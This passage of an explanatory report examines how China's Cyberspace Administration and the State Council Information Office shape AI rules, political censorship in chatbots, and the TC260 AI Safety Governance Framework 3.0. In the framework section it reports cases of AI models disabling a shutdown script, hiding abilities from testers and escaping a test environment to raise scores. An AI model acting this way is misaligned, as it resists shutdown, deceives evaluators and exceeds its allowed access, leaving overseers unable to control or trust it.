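| Duty after a breach | Delete, keep a record | Stop, delete, correct the model, report |

The chatbot filing has the same name, *beian*, as the simple registration of 2005, but it works much more like the approval that SCIO required of portals.

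The list of forbidden content has changed little. The 2023 measures still prohibit subversion, threats to national unity, ethnic hatred, obscenity, violence and false information. They no longer name cults or illegal demonstrations, but a general reference to content banned by other laws covers both.

The largest change is that the CAC tests samples of the data that goes into a model and of the answers that come out. SCIO relied on approved sources for the news that portals reprinted, but the CAC cannot do this with a chatbot, which composes a new answer each time. The CAC introduced security assessments in its 2017 news rules, and SCIO's 2005 rules had no equivalent.

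Other additions protect the user. The 2023 measures require companies to have consent or another legal ground for using personal data in training, and to take steps to keep minors from becoming addicted. The 2026 rule on human-like AI goes furthest. Xinhua's summary of its prohibitions lists the familiar threats to the state first, followed by encouraging self-harm, extracting private information, fostering emotional dependence and manipulating users into unreasonable decisions. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative. According to an analysis from the University of Cologne, the service must display a reminder after two hours of continuous use and may not prolong a conversation to stop a user from leaving. None of these protections has a precedent in the 2005 rules, which aimed to guide readers' opinions.

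In a December 2026 article for *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, CAC director Zhuang Rongwen wrote that governance was extending from information to data, algorithms, large models and agents. Officials, he wrote, now had to manage conduct and those responsible for it as well as content. His figures still come largely from the older work of controlling content. In 2021–2025 the authorities ran more than 60 campaigns to clean up the internet, removed 828 million items of "illegal and harmful" information and acted against 170 million accounts. These totals cover the whole internet, with no separate figures for AI.

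Zhuang also said that more than 1,300 generative AI services had been filed. The CAC counted 1,245 at the end of October, and at the autumn's rate of 133 new filings every two months, November's filings would account for the difference. He said these services had over five billion registered users, which must mean accounts, since he put the number of internet users in China at 1.125 billion.

### Political refusals in Chinese models

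The filing tests set a target for refusals but do not show how chatbots handle political questions in use. For *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics, in Chinese and English, to four Chinese models and five American ones. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. When the Chinese models replied, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

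The models may have done badly because they learned from Chinese text that censors had already purged. If that were the only reason, American models would have done nearly as badly in Chinese, and Chinese models much better in English. Pan and Xu found a larger gap between Chinese and American models than between languages, which suggests that the developers' choices also contributed.

The study cannot show that the CAC's rules caused those choices. Chinese companies had reasons to avoid political trouble long before 2023, and the portals already had in-house censors in 2000. A stronger test would compare versions of one model before and after its filing, or a company's domestic chatbot with the version it offers abroad. The models in the study are also old (the American ones included Llama 2 and GPT-4o), so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

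### Do propaganda origins explain the rules?

The argument that the CAC's origins shaped its AI rules is strongest for the rules on forbidden content. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Sheehan identifies control of information as a central goal of the early AI rules. The revision of the generative AI measures gives some idea of how firmly officials held to that goal.

The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI alone, in April 2023. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, gave companies three months to retrain a model after a forbidden answer, and allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan. Six other bodies joined the CAC in issuing the final version in July. That version required companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month limit, and exempted research and internal use. It also removed the fines set by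 the measures themselves and the power to terminate a service, and added articles encouraging innovation, according to PwC's August 2023 briefing. Officials gave way on requirements that would have been costly or impossible for companies to meet, but they made almost no political concessions, keeping the requirement to follow core socialist values and the list of political prohibitions.

This does not prove that the CAC's history was the reason. The police ministry and the broadcasting regulator also signed the final text, and both would have opposed subversion without SCIO's example. The list of banned content that the cabinet issued in 2000 already applied to every internet service. Any Chinese agency regulating AI that answers the public's questions would probably have banned much the same answers.

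Under the same leadership and in the same year, a technology ministry, MIIT, produced rules quite different from the CAC's. In April 2026 MIIT and nine other bodies issued measures on AI ethics. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review projects before they start, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of standards for humanoid robots, also published by MIIT, that deals with physical safety and liability. Part of the difference comes from the subject, because a research project or a robot does not address the public as a chatbot does. But the subjects are divided this way because the CAC has authority over online content.

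The CAC's role in AI also rests on laws and regulations that came after its founding. The Personal Information Protection Law gave it a role in privacy, and the cabinet's regulations on minors gave it grounds to restrict AI companions. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI that covers research, computing power, ethics and risk monitoring. Cowhig (2026), in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translates a Chinese legal scholar's argument that the article confirmed in statute what the CAC's rules on synthetic media and generative AI had already begun. On this account, the CAC's existing rules helped shape the amendment.

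Xi's backing helps explain why the CAC could bring stronger ministries into joint rules. It explains less about the content of those rules, since Xi has also pressed for faster AI development, and officials softened the 2023 measures and parts of the rule on AI companions. The final companion rule applies only to services with continuous emotional interaction. It also replaces a requirement for a human to take over the conversation in a suicidal crisis with a looser duty to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The same revision tightened protections for minors.

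The CAC shares AI regulation with other agencies. The science ministry co-signed the 2023 measures and issued general rules on research ethics that year, and MIIT later took the lead on the AI version of those rules. The ministries of education and commerce and the health commission have written guidelines for AI in their own sectors, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the planning commission's office for screening foreign investment blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, in spring 2026.

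The old split with the telecoms regulator persists even over internet services. Under the CAC's July 2026 draft revision of the cabinet's measures from 2000, the CAC would supervise content and the telecoms authority would decide who could enter the market. In December, Zhuang still listed that revision as work to be done.

A general AI law could change these boundaries. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have published proposals. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued against a single law, one on the ground that conditions were "not ripe". In July, the planning commission announced that it was speeding up the legislation.

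## Who speaks about AI and who makes the rules

SCIO lost its internet regulators in 2014 and signed none of the five binding AI rules. The Central Propaganda Department officials who use its name publish white papers on AI and hold press conferences where ministers and other officials present AI policy.

They also run the government's system of spokespeople. According to Sinopsis, the department regularly evaluates other departments under the SCIO name on how often they release news, how they handle sudden events and how well they shape public opinion. This gives SCIO some influence over how a ministry talks about AI, but none over what companies must do.

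### A press conference and a white paper in June 2026

SCIO released a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), at a press conference in Beijing on 17 June 2026. The speakers were Wang Yi, the foreign minister, and Zhou Haibing, a vice chairman of the planning commission. Neither Zhang's *China outlines next steps for advancing Global Governance Initiative* (2026) nor the report in Science and Technology Daily mentions a speaker from the CAC, although AI was on the agenda.

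Wang said that China was speeding up work on a World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body it has proposed, and invited others to join. Zhou said that China had promoted a UN General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, trained people from developing countries and held a World AI Conference for eight years in a row. He added that China would "explore" cooperation with other countries on AI regulation.

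None of this was binding. The press conference gave companies no new duties, and other governments could choose whether to join the proposed organisation. The firmest commitment was that China would host the next World AI Conference in Shanghai in July.

The white paper has no legal force either. SCIO published it in eight languages. Its purpose is to explain China's proposals and build international consensus, according to Xinhua's *China calls for unity, confidence, action to improve global governance* (2026). SCIO issued the paper, but in a Spanish translation, *Libro Blanco sobre Gobernanza Global del Gobierno Chino* (2026), the preface names "the Chinese government" as the author.

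Most of its 45 pages concern the United Nations, war, trade and the influence of developing countries. SCIO lists the misuse of AI among new security threats, and names AI, cyberspace and outer space as fields where international governance is weak. According to TRT World's *China calls for global AI body, greater Global South representation*, SCIO's remedies are the new cooperation organisation and UN-led governance. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) questions whether China will commit enough resources to match these ambitions.

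In its 2010 white paper on the internet, SCIO defended rules that its own staff enforced, but in 2026 it was presenting policies that other bodies write and carry out.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

At the June press conference Zhou said that AI governance affected the fate of all humanity and was a common task for every country. The sentence comes word for word from the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals that China presented at its Belt and Road Forum in October 2023. (The Global Governance Initiative, the subject of the June white paper, is a broader proposal that Xi made in 2025.)

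In the 2023 initiative, posted in Chinese on the foreign ministry's website, China calls on countries to put people first in developing AI, to obey local law when they supply AI products abroad, and to stop terrorists and criminal gangs from misusing the technology. It urges major powers to be cautious about military AI and opposes using an advantage in AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's politics. Other governments have no obligation to follow these appeals.

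Creemers said in an interview with Kuo for The Diplomat, *In a League of Its Own*, that the CAC had "significantly contributed" to the initiative, but he did not say to which parts. The passage on public opinion may have come from the CAC, which has the same worry at home, but it could also have come from the foreign ministry, which has long objected to interference in other countries' politics.

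Creemers also describes how the CAC and the foreign ministry divide international work. Under Lu Wei, the CAC tried to deal directly with international bodies that discuss internet governance. Since Lu's fall, it has mainly supported the foreign ministry, which takes the lead. The CAC's main international event is the World Internet Conference, held every year since 2014 in Wuzhen.

The foreign ministry's website also carries the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which the World AI Conference published in July 2025. That November, China submitted the text of the 2023 initiative to a UN panel on science and technology for development. SCIO is thus only one of several channels for official statements on AI, and probably not the most important one for foreign governments.

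### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The CAC also publishes AI policy through the standards committee TC260. On 14 September 2026, the committee released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice taken from the CAC's WeChat account, states that TC260 drafted the framework under the CAC's guidance, together with research institutes, companies and one of the CAC's own technical centres. The first two versions, from 2024 and 2025, were meant to carry out the 2023 initiative.

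TC260 sorts the risks of AI into three classes:

- inherent risks, from flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment
- application risks, from the way people use or misuse AI
- derivative risks, to society, the environment and ethics, including AI escaping human control

It then sets out technical and administrative countermeasures, followed by guidelines for developers, deployers, operators and users. The administrative measures include regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can test new products under supervision. TC260 explains in an appendix how to grade risks by where an AI system is used, how capable it is and how many people it reaches.

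The main additions in 2026 concern AI agents and robots. For agents, TC260 lists the risks of stolen credentials, excessive permissions, hijacked goals, tampered tools and corrupted memories, and devotes a separate appendix to managing them. It also cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real computer systems to raise their scores. TC260 warns in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself and that people may lose the ability to predict or control its development.

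One entry on the list is more political than technical. TC260 writes that "individual countries", almost certainly a reference to the United States, use export controls and technology monopolies to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. In its June white paper, SCIO similarly complained about countries that start technology wars and hold back others' development. TC260 also recommends the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Wang had promoted at SCIO's press conference, as a forum for international work.

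### From framework to rules

The framework does not bind companies. Wen Yuheng, an AI law researcher at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls it a benchmark that regulators may use when supervising AI products, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

It may still be a good guide to future requirements. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes what followed the first two versions. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to put it into practice. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks.

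Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC has kept its influence through these yearly updates instead of hurrying to issue new binding rules. The updates matter, but the CAC has also issued two more rules since the start of 2025.

Sheehan and Singer also concluded that version 2.0 of the framework was primarily for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and companies, not mainly a diplomatic document. TC260 chose to release it at Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, rather than at the UN meetings a week later, where China presented a separate proposal on spreading the use of AI. But TC260 also published an official English translation and linked the framework to the 2023 initiative, which suggests a foreign audience as well.

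Version 3.0 came out at the same event, again with an English text. Within a day, on 15 September, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about calls by American technology leaders to slow down AI development, and how China assessed the risks. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), Guo cited the framework as part of China's efforts to keep AI safe and controllable. He said no single country or company could solve the problem alone, but in Xinhua's account he neither supported nor rejected a slowdown.

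Guo's use of the framework does not undermine Sheehan and Singer's conclusion, because a spokesperson can cite any recent document that makes the government look responsible, even if it was written for another purpose.

### Officials in common

The strongest remaining connection between SCIO and the CAC is through their leaders. Zhuang Rongwen has headed the CAC since August 2018 and has been a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department since April of that year. Biographies still list him as a deputy director of SCIO, but they cite only 2018 sources for that post, so it is less certain than the other two.

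The CAC's directors are also deputy heads of the Central Propaganda Department, as Lu Wei and Xu Lin were before Zhuang. Creemers told Kuo that they hold the propaganda post by virtue of their office, though he called them heads rather than deputy heads. He added that local cyberspace and propaganda offices have similar links.

Xu took over SCIO on 21 August 2018, weeks after Zhuang had replaced him at the CAC. He continued to comment on online media, and told a conference in November 2020 that China must prevent capital from manipulating public opinion. In June 2022 he became head of the broadcasting regulator. The regulator co-signed two of the AI rules after he left.

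On 3 November 2026 the State Council removed Mo Gaoyi as head of SCIO. Xinhua's announcement, *China's State Council announces removal of officials* (2026), gave no reason and named no successor.

### How to read an official statement on AI

News reports often blur who issued a Chinese document. TC260's name is on the cover of Framework 3.0. The next day, Guo attributed it to "relevant authorities", and a day later an editor's note in China Daily credited "the Chinese government". A reader who saw only the editor's note could easily mistake the technical guidance for a government regulation.

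A document's weight depends on whose name is on it, what kind of document it is and who can enforce it.

| Document | Name it carries | Kind of document | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global governance white paper, 2026 | SCIO | Statement of policy | Nobody |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | China, through the foreign ministry | Diplomatic proposal | Nobody |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | The World AI Conference | Diplomatic proposal | Nobody |
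| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 | TC260 | Technical guidance | Nobody directly |
| National standard for generative AI, 2025 | The market regulator and the standards agency | Recommended standard | The CAC, indirectly, through filings |
| Rule on human-like AI, 2026 | The CAC and four other bodies | Binding rule | The CAC and other regulators |

The issuer's name on a document does not always show who oversees the issuer or whether the text is binding. TC260 formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, but Creemers, Sheehan and Singer all place it under the CAC. The CAC also issues non-binding texts, such as its guidelines on AI agents. The title is often a better clue to a document's legal force. Binding rules from Chinese ministries usually have "measures" (*banfa*) or "provisions" (*guiding*) in their titles, while "initiative", "framework" and "white paper"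 indicate texts without legal force.

Standards are harder to classify. The *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) has the code GB/T, which marks it as a recommended standard, and departing from it is not in itself illegal. But the CAC bases its filing tests for chatbots on an earlier version, so a company that ignores the standard risks rejection.

### Two jobs or one propaganda system?

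On one view, SCIO now explains policy, while the CAC makes and enforces rules. The legal evidence supports this, since the CAC can refuse a filing or suspend a service and SCIO can do neither. The CAC also spends much of its time on privacy, data exports and security reviews, which have little to do with publicity. Smith and Logan counted the Central Propaganda Department among the rivals that held the CAC back under Lu Wei, which suggests that the CAC and the department were not simply parts of one organisation.

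The opposing view is that SCIO and the CAC are both outlets of a single propaganda system. SCIO is a name that the Central Propaganda Department uses, and the CAC's director is one of that department's deputy heads. The links extend below the leadership. Sinopsis found that a centre that had trained propaganda officials for SCIO's parent office moved to the CAC in 2015, although it now trains only people who work on internet affairs.

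In their statements on AI, TC260 and SCIO both complained about technology restrictions and promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization. This similarity is weaker evidence of a connection between them than it looks, because the foreign ministry and the planning commission also promoted the organisation, and neither grew out of the propaganda system. The Party leadership expects all four bodies to follow a common line, so agreement among them is normal.

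The shared posts matter more, because they give propaganda leaders a way to influence the CAC. It is not known how often they use it, or how often they did in Lu Wei's time. A documented case in which the Central Propaganda Department ordered the CAC to approve or reject an AI service would support the single-system view much more strongly than the list of posts does.

The division between speaking about AI and making the rules matters to a company offering a chatbot in China, because only the CAC can stop the launch. The division is less useful for judging what either body publishes about AI, because SCIO is not a neutral press office and the CAC also has reasons to present its own rules favourably.
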